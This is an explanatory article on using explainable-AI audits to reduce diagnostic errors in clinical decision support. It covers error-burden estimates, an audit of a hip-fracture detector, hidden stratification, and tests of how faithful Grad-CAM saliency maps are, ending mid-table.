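# Explainable AI audits and diagnostic errors in clinical decision support

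## Diagnostic errors, decision support and the two uses of explanations

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk score or an alert about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to read X-rays, to watch for patients who are getting worse and, more recently, to propose diagnoses in ordinary prose. Many of the models in this software return only an answer. Explainable AI is the field that tries to add an explanation, meaning information about why the model gave that answer.

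Researchers hope that explanations will reduce diagnostic errors in two ways. Auditors can use them to search for a model's faults across many cases, and clinicians can use them to judge a single suggestion about a patient. Both uses depend on defining diagnostic error and measuring how often it happens, which is difficult.

### Diagnostic error and its burden

A 2015 report by the US National Academy of Medicine defines a diagnostic error as a failure to work out accurately and in time what is wrong with the patient, or to tell the patient. This is the standard definition, and the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) treats it as authoritative. A diagnosis is wrong when the clinician names the wrong condition, missed when nobody identifies a condition that is present, and late when the delay lets the condition worsen or reduces the benefit of treatment. These categories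 overlap because a missed diagnosis is usually discovered only when somebody makes it later. AHRQ also records the objections that nobody has standardised "accurate" or "timely" and that reviewers judge a case already knowing how it turned out.

A Swiss study suggests how much the count of diagnostic errors depends on judgment. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, had two internists review the records of 347 patients from the internal medicine wards of five hospitals. The internists scored each record from 1 to 7 on whether the treating team had missed an opportunity for a correct and timely diagnosis, and a score of 5 or more counted as an error. They found at least one error in 52 patients (15%), of whom 43 were harmed, five severely. Working independently, however, the two reviewers agreed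 on an error in only 18 patients and disagreed about 48, so most of the errors were counted only after discussion. Their raw agreement of 86% came largely from records in which neither found an error. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.43. Earlier studies put the error rate among inpatients between 5% and 23%.

The most complete national estimate of harm from diagnostic error is for the United States. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) calculated that about 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled after a missed or late diagnosis, with a plausible range from 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of them die.

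Nobody counted these patients one by one; the team got the number by multiplication. They took the yearly number of new cases of 15 dangerous diseases, using hospital discharges from 2012 to 2014 for infections and vascular events (strokes, clots and the like) and registry data from 2014 for cancers. They then applied two rates from earlier research: the share of patients with each disease whose diagnosis clinicians miss or delay, and the share who come to serious harm because of it. For stroke the sums are

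952,000 cases × 17.5% ≈ 166,000 missed or late diagnoses

952,000 cases × 9.8% ≈ 94,000 serious harms.

Adding the other vascular events, infections and cancers brings the harms to 603,000. In clinical studies, those three groups of disease account for 75.8% of all serious harms from diagnostic error, so dividing 603,000 by 0.758 gives the total of 795,000.

The harm rates are probably the least certain input. Newman-Toker and colleagues started from five studies in which 374 of 1,216 errors led to serious harm, then adjusted that proportion for each disease using severity data from malpractice claims. The total also depends on how cases are counted, and it fell to 549,000 when the team used only the principal diagnosis on each hospital record. The team leaves open how many of the harms were preventable. They put the risk of serious harm below 0.1% per medical visit, so the total is large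 mainly because there are over a billion visits a year.

Some other well-known figures have less evidence behind them. An AHRQ report suggested that US emergency departments may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients, but *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that this number is extrapolated from four small studies outside the country. Newman-Toker and colleagues took disease-specific error rates from the same report but did not base their estimate on its overall figure. The objection therefore does little to undermine the 795,000 estimate, though it weakens one of the cross-checks they offer in its support.

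The 795,000 also leaves out people who are treated for a disease they do not have and people who undergo needless tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *The economics of diagnostic safety*, estimated the direct cost of misdiagnosis, underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis together at 17.5% of health spending. Software that finds more disease by flagging more people could lower the American figure and raise the OECD figure.

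### Three kinds of decision support

An image classifier assigns an image to a category, such as fracture or no fracture, malignant or benign, usually with a probability. Developers train it on many correctly labeled images, and it learns whatever features predict the label. Some of those features have nothing to do with disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The mark then predicts pneumonia, and a classifier can learn to depend on it. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A classifier that relies on the mark works well enough on data from the same hospital but fails when the mark no longer predicts the disease.

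A risk model uses entries in the patient's record, such as age, heart rate, laboratory results and prescriptions, to estimate the probability of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software can recompute this risk score as new entries arrive and send an alert when it crosses a threshold. Shortcuts occur in these models as well. For example, a doctor's order for a blood culture may predict infection only because the doctor already suspects one, in which case the alert adds little to what the doctor knows.

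A clinician can describe a case to a language model, sometimes attaching a scan, and get back a diagnosis or a list of candidates with written reasons. Much of the appeal is that a physician can check these reasons against what she knows. But Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) warn in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that these models tend to write explanations that sound convincing but contain errors.

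### Counting the software's errors

Take 100 imaginary patients, ten of whom have pneumonia, and a classifier that flags some of them.

| | Pneumonia present | Pneumonia absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | 8 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 17 |
| Software does not flag the patient | 2 (false negatives) | 81 (true negatives) | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A false positive is a case the system flags although the disease is absent; when the output is an alert, it is usually called a false alarm. A false negative is a case the system does not flag although the disease is present. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 81 out of 90, or 90%. Even at these rates, more than half of the flags (9 of 17) are wrong,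 because patients without pneumonia far outnumber those with it.

The software's sensitivity is easy to raise by lowering the probability threshold at which it flags a patient. If it now flags nine of the ten patients with pneumonia and 18 of the 90 without, one more patient gets a timely diagnosis and nine more get a false positive. Newman-Toker and colleagues argue that this tradeoff should not count as better diagnosis, and that a real improvement raises sensitivity and specificity together. The same standard applies to explanations. If an explanation only makes clinicians more willing to accept whatever the software flags, they will catch more disease but also treat more healthy people, much as they would if the threshold were lowered.

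### The clinician's error and the software's error

Decision support involves two kinds of error that call for opposite responses. The first is the clinician's, which the software might catch. In 40 of the 52 Swiss patients with an error, the treating team considered the right diagnosis late or not at all, and in 26 it gave too much weight to a competing one. Marx and colleagues describe a patient with fever and a red, swollen leg whose doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection. When the patient deteriorated overnight, they suspected a clot in the lungs. The patient actually had necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue and needs urgent surgery, and surgeons operated the next morning. A second source of hypotheses, even a mediocre one, might have helped in such a case if the doctors had taken it seriously.

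The software can also make errors, which the clinician has to catch. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked the use of AI in diagnosis first among its concerns for the year. It warned in *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access, and surge in preventable diseases* (2026) that without strong safeguards and clinical oversight, these systems can add to the missed, late and incorrect diagnoses they are supposed to reduce. In the imaginary table, the clinician would have to notice the two patients the software missed and reject the nine it flagged wrongly, without yet knowing who has pneumonia.

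Clinicians can over-rely on a decision support system by following its output when it is wrong, which is also called automation bias, or under-rely on it by rejecting its output when it is right. Advising them to trust the software more or less only reduces one error by increasing the other. They need a way to tell good outputs from bad ones case by case, which explanations are supposed to provide.

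The rate at which doctors agree with wrong outputs overstates their over-reliance on the software, because some of them might have made the same mistake without it. Experimenters therefore need a comparison group that sees the same patients without the software. They also need cases on which the software errs, ideally many, because a trial of a nearly perfect model offers almost no chance to test whether explanations help people catch its mistakes.

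### Two readers of explanations

An auditor and a clinician may need different things from the same explanation. An explainable AI audit is a structured search for a model's faults that uses explanations as part of the evidence. The auditor has many cases, knows the correct diagnosis for most of them and can follow up a suspicion with further tests. The aim is to find failure modes, the kinds of cases on which the model errs repeatedly. If explanations for 60 of 200 false positives show the classifier depending on the corner of the image, the auditor has a lead, and the remedy is to retrain the model, restrict its use or keep it out of the hospital. A clinician reading an explanation at the bedside has one patient and a few minutes, and doesn't know the correct diagnosis. If the explanation highlights the corner of the image, she has only that one case from which to decide whether to override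 the output, which is her only remedy.

Four kinds of explanation recur in the medical literature:

- A heat map, or saliency map, is an image overlay marking the regions that most affected a classifier's output.
- A Shapley value is the share of a model's score credited to one input, such as the patient's heart rate.
- A counterfactual image is a copy of the original, altered just enough to change the classifier's output, so that the viewer can look for what differs.
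- A chain-of-thought explanation is step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out with its answer.

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that an explanation's success depends on the user, the context, the model and the explanation itself, so researchers cannot establish it by checking explanations against a reference dataset. There is less evidence from users than the number of publications suggests. Of 274 papers on healthcare applications that passed the review's earlier screening, the reviewers excluded 84 because they contained no evaluation with users and another 19 because the AI was simulated. After further exclusions, 82 studies remained.

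### Four conditions for preventing an error

An explanation can prevent a diagnostic error only if four things go right. In the example used here, the classifier that depends on the portable machine's mark has returned a 90% probability of pneumonia and a heat map for a patient whose lungs are clear.

1. **The explanation is faithful.** Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Here the heat map should be bright over the mark. If it is bright over the lungs instead, it gives the clinician a false reason to believe the result.
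2. **It makes the fault visible.** A faithful explanation can still leave the fault out of sight. Had the classifier depended on the overall contrast of portable images, the heat map might well have lit up the lungs, correctly, without any hint that contrast was what mattered there. A heat map marks where the influential pixels are and leaves the viewer to guess what about them counted.
3. **The reader recognises the fault.** A radiologist may see the bright corner and take it for noise, or never look at the corner because the lungs hold her attention.
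4. **The reader then decides correctly.** Having spotted the problem, she should set the output aside and read the image herself. She may still call it pneumonia. And a bad reason does not prove a wrong answer, since plenty of patients on portable machines do have pneumonia, so a clinician who rejects every output with a suspicious heat map will throw away correct ones.

An auditor's final decision is about the model, and it is correct if the repair or restriction removes the failure mode without creating another.

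Because each step depends on those before it, moderate losses compound. If every step succeeded four times in five, the explanation would prevent about 41% of the errors it could in principle prevent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This figure is only illustrative and ignores the new errors that a misleading explanation can cause. Still, because the losses compound, a good result at one step, such as showing that heat maps are faithful, cannot replace measuring what clinicians decide. Each of the cases below tests one or more of the four conditions, beginning with a model that detects hip fractures.

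## A hip-fracture detector audited before clinical use

Up to one in ten patients with a suspected hip fracture get no firm diagnosis from their first X-ray. Further scans reveal a fracture in about a third of them. These scans delay treatment, and patients who wait longer tend to stay in hospital longer and are more likely to die.

A team in Adelaide trained a classifier to improve hip-fracture detection from the first X-ray, then checked it for faults before any hospital used it. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) describes both the accuracy tests and the audit. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, led the study and helped write the audit procedure that the team followed. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted that procedure from a general method for auditing AI systems.

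### The steps of the audit

Liu and colleagues want auditors to look for the worst mistake a system could make, whereas most studies measure its best performance. They also count a correct answer as an error if the reasoning behind it will probably fail on another patient, as when a classifier correctly flags a melanoma because a surgeon has drawn on the skin around it. These cases count as successes in accuracy figures, so an auditor needs other evidence, such as an explanation, to catch them.

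**Defining the task.** The auditor writes down the software's purpose and expected benefits. The hip detector was meant to find fractures at the top of the thigh bone on frontal X-rays in an emergency department. A positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team, and the hospital could expect faster surgery and fewer extra scans. The auditor also names any outcome so bad that it should never happen.

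To list possible errors and their causes, Liu and colleagues use failure modes and effects analysis, a method borrowed from engineering. The auditor traces the patient's path from the X-ray request to treatment and asks at each point what could go wrong, which component would be responsible and what would happen to the patient. The fault may lie in the image, the model, the workflow or the doctor who reads the output. For example, the Adelaide team had not trained the detector on hips with metal implants, so other software has to recognise those images and keep them from reaching the detector.

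**Ranking the consequences.** Auditors score each possible failure for severity, likely frequency and how easily staff would detect it before it did harm. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The team left out detection because most of the failures would have been hard for staff to catch, so nearly all would have had the same score. Auditors usually multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". A rare failure that could injure or kill a patient (4 × 1) then ranks level with a harmless one that happens several times a day (1 × 4). This is one reason to heed the warning from Liu and colleagues that the number helps to set priorities but does not measure safety.

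**Collecting the evidence.** The auditor gathers test data, documents about the model and earlier evaluations, including any heat maps. A hospital that has bought a product can rarely see its code. Liu and colleagues think the hospital can do most of the audit without the code if it can submit new cases and see the outputs. They give the training data low priority, because a deep learning model can make almost no errors on the cases it was trained on and still do badly on new ones.

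After the tests, the auditor decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, proposes ways to reduce it, writes a report for developers and users, and sets a date for the next audit.

### Three kinds of test

In exploratory error analysis, the auditor reviews every false positive and false negative and looks for what they have in common, using correctly classified cases as a comparison. Liu and colleagues include heat maps in this step to help the auditor form hypotheses.

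Subgroup testing compares a model's performance across groups of patients. Some labels, such as age, sex or hospital, already exist. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a model that screens eye photographs for diabetic damage. Its specificity ranged from 73.3% to 92.2% across ten groups of patients. Other labels, such as fracture type, exist only if a specialist reviews the images and adds them. Because the groups are often small and the comparisons many, some differences will arise by chance, so the auditor should confirm any worrying one in a larger sample.

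Adversarial testing means deliberately changing the inputs, or collecting especially difficult ones, to see when the model fails. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, misled a COVID-19 classifier with the markers that show left and right on a chest X-ray. Oakden-Rayner reports error analysis and subgroup tests for the hip detector but no adversarial tests.

### Accuracy in Adelaide

The team trained the detector on 45,786 images of single hips, 11% of them fractured, from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. They tested it on 4,577 images of other patients from the same hospital's emergency department, 640 of which showed a fracture. They established the correct diagnoses from X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records covering at least six months. Surgeons had treated 91.5% of the fractures, so the labels are unusually reliable.

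To compare the detector with doctors, the team showed 13 clinicians 200 fractures and 200 intact hips from the test images. Five radiologists worked on diagnostic monitors, while three other radiologists and five doctors from other specialties used ordinary screens. The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact hip. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

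| Reader | AUC |
|---|---|
| Detector | 0.994 |
| Radiologists, diagnostic monitors | 0.969 |
| Radiologists, ordinary screens | 0.943 |
| Other doctors, ordinary screens | 0.902 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors. They knew nothing about the patient except that this was an emergency visit, and the team counted the answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a negative.

The team chose a threshold of 0.62 on development data to turn scores into yes-or-no answers, aiming to match the best reader's sensitivity. On the 400 images, sensitivity was 95.5% and specificity was 99.5%, with nine missed fractures and one false positive. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* reports a sensitivity of 94.5% for the best radiologist and a specificity of 97% for the doctors. The detector did almost as well on the full set of 4,577 images, where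 fractures were as common as in the emergency department.

### The threshold fails at another hospital

The team then ran the detector, unchanged, on 81 images from Stanford University Hospital in California. The AUC was 0.98, hardly lower than in Adelaide. But at the threshold of 0.62, sensitivity fell to 75%. The detector missed ten of 40 fractures, compared with about two expected from the Adelaide results. Even with so few fractures, chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since the exact 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, roughly 59% to 87%, lies below the Adelaide figure. Oakden-Rayner judges that the detector would have been clinically unusable at Stanford.

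The two results are compatible because the AUC depends only on how the images rank against each other. Suppose fractures score around 0.9 and intact hips around 0.1 at one hospital, while at another they score around 0.5 and 0.01. The ranking is perfect at both, but with a threshold of 0.62 the software detects every fracture at the first hospital and none at the second. Oakden-Rayner writes that she and her colleagues have no reasonable explanation for why the scores fell at Stanford.

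When the team lowered the threshold to 0.0001 after the fact, sensitivity rose to 97.4% and specificity fell to 87.8%. If fractures made up 14% of images, as they did in the Adelaide test set, the new threshold would produce about 105 false positives per 1,000 images, compared with about eight in Adelaide. The true figures could well be worse, because the team chose the threshold using the same 81 images they used to evaluate it.

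### A cluster of errors in abnormal bones

The subgroup tests turned up little. The detector did slightly worse in patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. Oakden-Rayner had also labelled each fracture by location and by how far the broken ends had moved apart. The radiologists beat the detector only on the nine subtle fractures (0.982 against 0.964).

She then looked at the errors one by one and noticed that a disproportionate number involved abnormal bones. Nobody had labelled the images for this, so the team went back through all 400. They identified six hips with either a severe deformity of the femoral head, the ball of the joint, or Paget's disease, which disrupts the renewal of bone and changes its texture on an X-ray. The detector missed two fractures among the six and flagged one intact hip. Its error rate on these hips was therefore 50%, against 2.5% for the whole set.

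With three errors in only six images, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner also defined the group after seeing which cases the detector got wrong, which tends to exaggerate a difference. She accepts that the finding is statistically unreliable but argues that an audit aims to discover possible failures, which others can then confirm. The full test set of 4,577 images may already allow a better estimate. At the reported error rates, it contains about 70 errors, and labelling the abnormal bones in it would show whether the cluster is real.

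The detector also missed a fracture whose ends had moved far apart. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) quotes Oakden-Rayner describing the image as one that "even a lay person would recognise as completely abnormal". The subgroup tests had not revealed this problem, because the AUC was 1.0 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. A fracture can score higher than practically every intact hip and still be missed because its score is below 0.62.

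Oakden-Rayner says these risks "were only detected via audit". That is fair for the missed fracture and the abnormal bones, although the ten errors were already counted in the accuracy figures and the audit added a radiologist's review of them. An ordinary test on outside data found the loss of sensitivity at Stanford.

### How an average hides a cluster

Hidden stratification occurs when a model performs much worse on some unlabelled group of cases than its overall score suggests. An imaginary test of 1,000 hip X-rays shows how it arises.

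| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bones | 980 | 10 | 1% |
| Abnormal bones | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The overall rate is an average weighted by the size of each group:

(0.98 × 1%) + (0.02 × 50%) ≈ 2%.

If the developers eliminated the model's errors on abnormal bones, its accuracy would rise only from 98% to 99%, a difference that chance could produce in a test of this size. A model that made 25 evenly spread errors would have lower accuracy but be far safer for patients with Paget's disease.

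The hidden group can also be the one that matters most. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a classifier that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 among patients with a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 among patients without one. The classifier had learned to detect the drain, so it worked better on patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis than on those who might have needed its help.

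### Searching for clusters automatically

A radiologist doesn't have time to look through ten thousand errors, and she will tend to see the patterns she already knows. Software can do part of the search. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. A clustering program groups images with similar lists, so nobody has to guess in advance which label to group them by. The auditor then calculates the error rate in each group, and a specialist looks at the worst groups to work out what their images have in common.

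Liu and colleagues note that clustering has helped auditors find unlabelled subsets of cases, but they consider such exploratory tools weak evidence of risk on their own. Part of the problem is that a small number of errors can cluster by chance. If a program divided the 400 hip images into 20 equal groups and the ten errors fell at random, there would be about a one in five chance that some group contained three or more of them. Such a group would look like the Paget's cluster without indicating a real weakness in the detector.

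The groups may also reflect something other than disease. When Liu and colleagues plotted brain scans from four sources, the scans differed most by the hospital that had made them. A clustering program run on those images would probably have sorted them by hospital. That would be useful to know, because a classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut if one site contributes more sick patients than the others, but it would not help find a rare disease. Whatever groups the program returns, someone has to identify the feature that the images in a group share, label it in new images and measure the error rate again.

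### What the heat maps contributed

The team produced heat maps with Grad-CAM, a common method. The maps were often bright along the inner edge of the femoral neck, the narrow part of the bone just below the ball. This edge forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists check because a break in it suggests a fracture. To that extent, the detector seemed to use the same evidence as a doctor. But the outer edge of the neck was almost always dark, even in images where the fracture clearly broke through it and the detector was right.

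This suggested why the detector missed the obvious fracture. In that image, the displaced pieces of bone happened to form what looks like an unbroken Shenton's line. If the detector depends mainly on the inner edge, it may have treated the false line as a sign of an intact hip. Oakden-Rayner calls the idea speculative, since it rests on one case. She also cautions against reading too much into heat maps, because even an untrained network can produce convincing ones. An auditor could check the idea with an adversarial test, digitally repairing the outer edge in a set of images of fractured hips and seeing whether the scores change.

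The heat maps led to a hypothesis about one error and a general worry that the detector is more brittle than a human reader. The team found the abnormal-bone cluster without the maps, by reading the errors and adding labels, and needed only 81 images with known diagnoses to find the loss of sensitivity. In an essay in the thesis, Oakden-Rayner and two co-authors argue that explanations are useful to auditors when many of them show the same pattern, but that one explanation should not reassure a clinician about an individual patient. The hip audit fits this view, though even the consistent pattern across many maps led to no confirmed fault.

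### From a finding to a mitigation

Developers who find a fault can retrain the model, but a hospital that finds one can only change how it uses the product.

The detector needs a new threshold to address its loss of sensitivity at Stanford, but it does not need retraining. A hospital would run it on local images with known diagnoses, choose a threshold that gives acceptable results and check that threshold on further images. A new threshold would do little for abnormal bones, where the detector both missed fractures and flagged an intact hip.

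Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring false positives in deformed hips and, if the failure mode proves real, excluding these patients from the detector's intended use. Exclusion works only if staff can recognise the patients before the software runs. Paget's disease may appear in the medical record, but some patients will learn they have it from the same X-ray the detector reads. Liu and colleagues also worry that exclusion could leave some groups with worse care than others. A hospital could instead warn its doctors to disregard the output whenever the bone looks abnormal. The warning would cost the hospital almost nothing, but it depends on a busy emergency doctor noticing the abnormality and remembering the warning.

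Retraining addresses the cause more directly. Developers can add more images of abnormal bones, give the existing ones more weight or generate artificial examples. Other teams have used retraining to remove shortcuts they found with counterfactual images. Retraining takes longer than adding a warning, and a large enough change may require new approval from a regulator. The retrained model may also make new errors, so it needs its own audit.

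None of these measures deals with the obvious fracture. It belongs to no known group, so there are no patients to exclude and no specific cases to retrain on. The remaining protection is a doctor who looks at every X-ray, whatever the software concludes. Liu and colleagues also recommend a "hard stop" for products already in use, in which the hospital sets a minimum performance level in advance and withdraws the software if it falls below it.

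### Audits of products already in use

Few people have both the clinical and the computing skills for this work, and Liu and colleagues leave open who should do it. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that every practice using AI appoint a radiologist to run regular audits.

University Hospitals Birmingham, a large group of English public hospitals, has applied the procedure to commercial products. One is DERM, which Skin Analytics sells for sorting patients with suspected skin cancer by whether they need to see a specialist. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) is a protocol for taking DERM through all the stages, with all three kinds of test, and interviewing the staff and developers involved. It contains no results.

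The published evidence on DERM is mostly performance figures. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reported a sensitivity for melanoma of between 95% and 100% in 14,500 cases from two hospitals, including one in Birmingham. Some of the authors worked for the manufacturer. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out in a commentary that the company modified DERM part way through the data collection. Such changes are a general difficulty for auditors, because a new version may remove some failure modes and introduce others.

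Exclusions from the data can also hide failures. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers DERM's first three months at a hospital service. Its sensitivity and specificity figures come from 353 lesions and exclude those for which DERM gave no diagnosis because the image was too poor. This exclusion is standard in accuracy studies, but an auditor would want to know who the affected patients were and what happened to them.

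These gaps matter more as clinicians check fewer cases themselves. Skin Analytics says in *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* that DERM can remove the need for up to 95% of urgent face-to-face appointments. Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a report for NHS England, examines the use of DERM without a clinician checking each case and estimates savings of up to £86 per case. If nobody checks lesions that DERM classes as benign, a cluster of missed cancers could go unnoticed until the patients return.

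Birmingham has also audited ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it rates them as normal with high confidence. According to *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the team used language software to classify 82,761 reports by clinicians and compared the results with ChestLink's. ChestLink, the clinician or the language software may be wrong when the results disagree, so someone has to look at the image. The radiologist Sonam Vadera took on a case-by-case review of the disagreements after the total had passed 140,000 X-rays, according to GSTT CSC's profile of her, *Sonam Vadera*. Such a review can only find errors on which ChestLink and the clinician differ, so it would not find a small tumour that both missed.

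## Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines

The heat maps in the hip audit looked plausible because they were often bright along an edge of bone that radiologists also check. An auditor needs to know separately whether such a map marks the disease and whether it marks what the classifier used. Researchers assess the first, localisation, by comparing maps with radiologists' outlines. They test the second, faithfulness, by altering the model or the image and checking whether the map is consistent with the result.

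### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Much of this research concerns Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in 2016. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The last layer of filters produces a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly a pattern, such as a hazy texture, appears in each part of the image. The rest of the network combines these maps into a score for each class.

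For every cell of every feature map, the software calculates a gradient, the rate at which the class score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients within each feature map to get one weight for that map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the class, Aₖ(i, j) is the value in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells. Finally, the software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them up cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

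heat map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

In a simplified example, the pneumonia classifier that depends on the mark from a portable X-ray machine has only three feature maps of four cells each. The cells are listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, and the mark is at the top left.

| Pattern | Gradients | Weight (average) | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed marks | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
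| Hazy texture | 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0, 1, 2, 1 |
| Clear lung | −0.1, −0.3, −0.1, −0.3 | −0.2 | 0, 3, 1, 2 |

The totals are:

top left: 0.5 × 6 = 3.0

top right: 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, which becomes 0

bottom left: 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

bottom right: 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.2, which becomes 0.

The finished map is bright in the corner with the mark and almost dark elsewhere.

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative totals to show only what raised the score, so the viewer does not see the evidence against pneumonia. The map also loses detail because the grids in the networks they used had 14 × 14 cells, each covering about 0.5% of the image, and the software has to stretch them to fit the X-ray. Averaging the gradients discards information about position, so a pattern that raises the score in one lung and lowers it equally in the other gets a weight of zero and does not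 appear on the map.

### Maps against outlines

The best-known comparison with radiologists is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, which Saporta, Gui and colleagues published in 2022. They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, on Stanford chest X-rays in which radiologists had outlined ten conditions. Radiologists' outlines differ, so a separate group marked the same images to show how well a human would score.

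The overlap measure was intersection over union, the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. If an outline covers 100 pixels, a map covers 200 and they share 60, the result is 60/240, or 25%. A heat map fades gradually, so someone must choose how bright a pixel has to be to count. A second measure, the hit rate, doesn't require this choice because it is the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the outline.

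Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all of them did worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and its maps were also worse when the classifier was less confident. In its headline about the study, Harvard Medical School described the approach as not ready for general use.

The gap has persisted with newly trained classifiers. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 520 findings from the Stanford benchmark. With a convolutional network, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of them, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The hit rate varied by condition, from 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data to 5.3% for thickening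 of the lung lining in images from Vietnam. An enlarged heart takes up a large area in a predictable place, so the brightest point can fall inside its outline even if the map reflects nothing specific to the patient.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured how well a map can score just because the disease tends to appear in the same place. They averaged the outlines of collapsed lungs in their training and validation data into one fixed picture and used it as the "map" for every test patient. On a scale where 1 means the brightest pixels match the outline perfectly, this picture scored 0.142. Of the eight methods they tested, only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, did significantly better, at 0.224. Grad-CAM did no better than the fixed picture. A network trained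 to draw the outlines scored 0.404, so a hospital that wants to know where the disease is should probably buy software made to locate it.

### Scrambling the model

A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and made new heat maps of the same images at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

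Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps of the plain gradients. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients while working back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did no better. The unchanging maps mostly traced edges in the image, and a simple edge detector that uses no model produced very similar pictures. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the network connects the scan with a diagnosis.

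Looking at the maps was not enough to reveal the problem. Integrated gradients, another common method, multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a blank one, so the shape of the image appears in the map. A bird's outline was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, even though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original.

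Arun and colleagues repeated the weight test on chest X-rays. They scored the similarity of two maps from 0 to 1 and set each method's limit at the average similarity between maps of different patients. A method passed if its maps before and after scrambling the network were no more similar than that limit. Five of the eight methods failed on collapsed lungs and two on pneumonia. XRAI, the best at finding the disease, failed on both. Its maps of collapsed lungs before and after scrambling had a similarity of 0.81, above the limit of 0.63.

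The passes are weaker evidence than they seem. Grad-CAM passed narrowly on collapsed lungs (0.430 to 0.435) but comfortably on pneumonia. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, also passed on both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to remove this influence. A failure is therefore a good reason not to use a method on the model and dataset tested, but not a reason to reject it everywhere.

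Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice from different random starting points. The two classifiers detected collapsed lungs about equally well, with AUCs of 0.889 and 0.907, but for most methods, the two classifiers' maps of the same X-rays had a similarity below 0.5. The classifiers may have used different features, in which case the maps should differ. Either way, an auditor who has studied the maps for one version of a product cannot assume that they apply to the next version.

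### Passing one test and failing the other

In the tests on collapsed lungs, XRAI marked the disease better than Grad-CAM but depended less on what the network had learned. These two results can differ because a classifier doesn't have to use signs of the disease at all.

| | Map shows what the classifier used | Map shows something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bright over the disease | The classifier is using the diseased area | The map may hide a shortcut |
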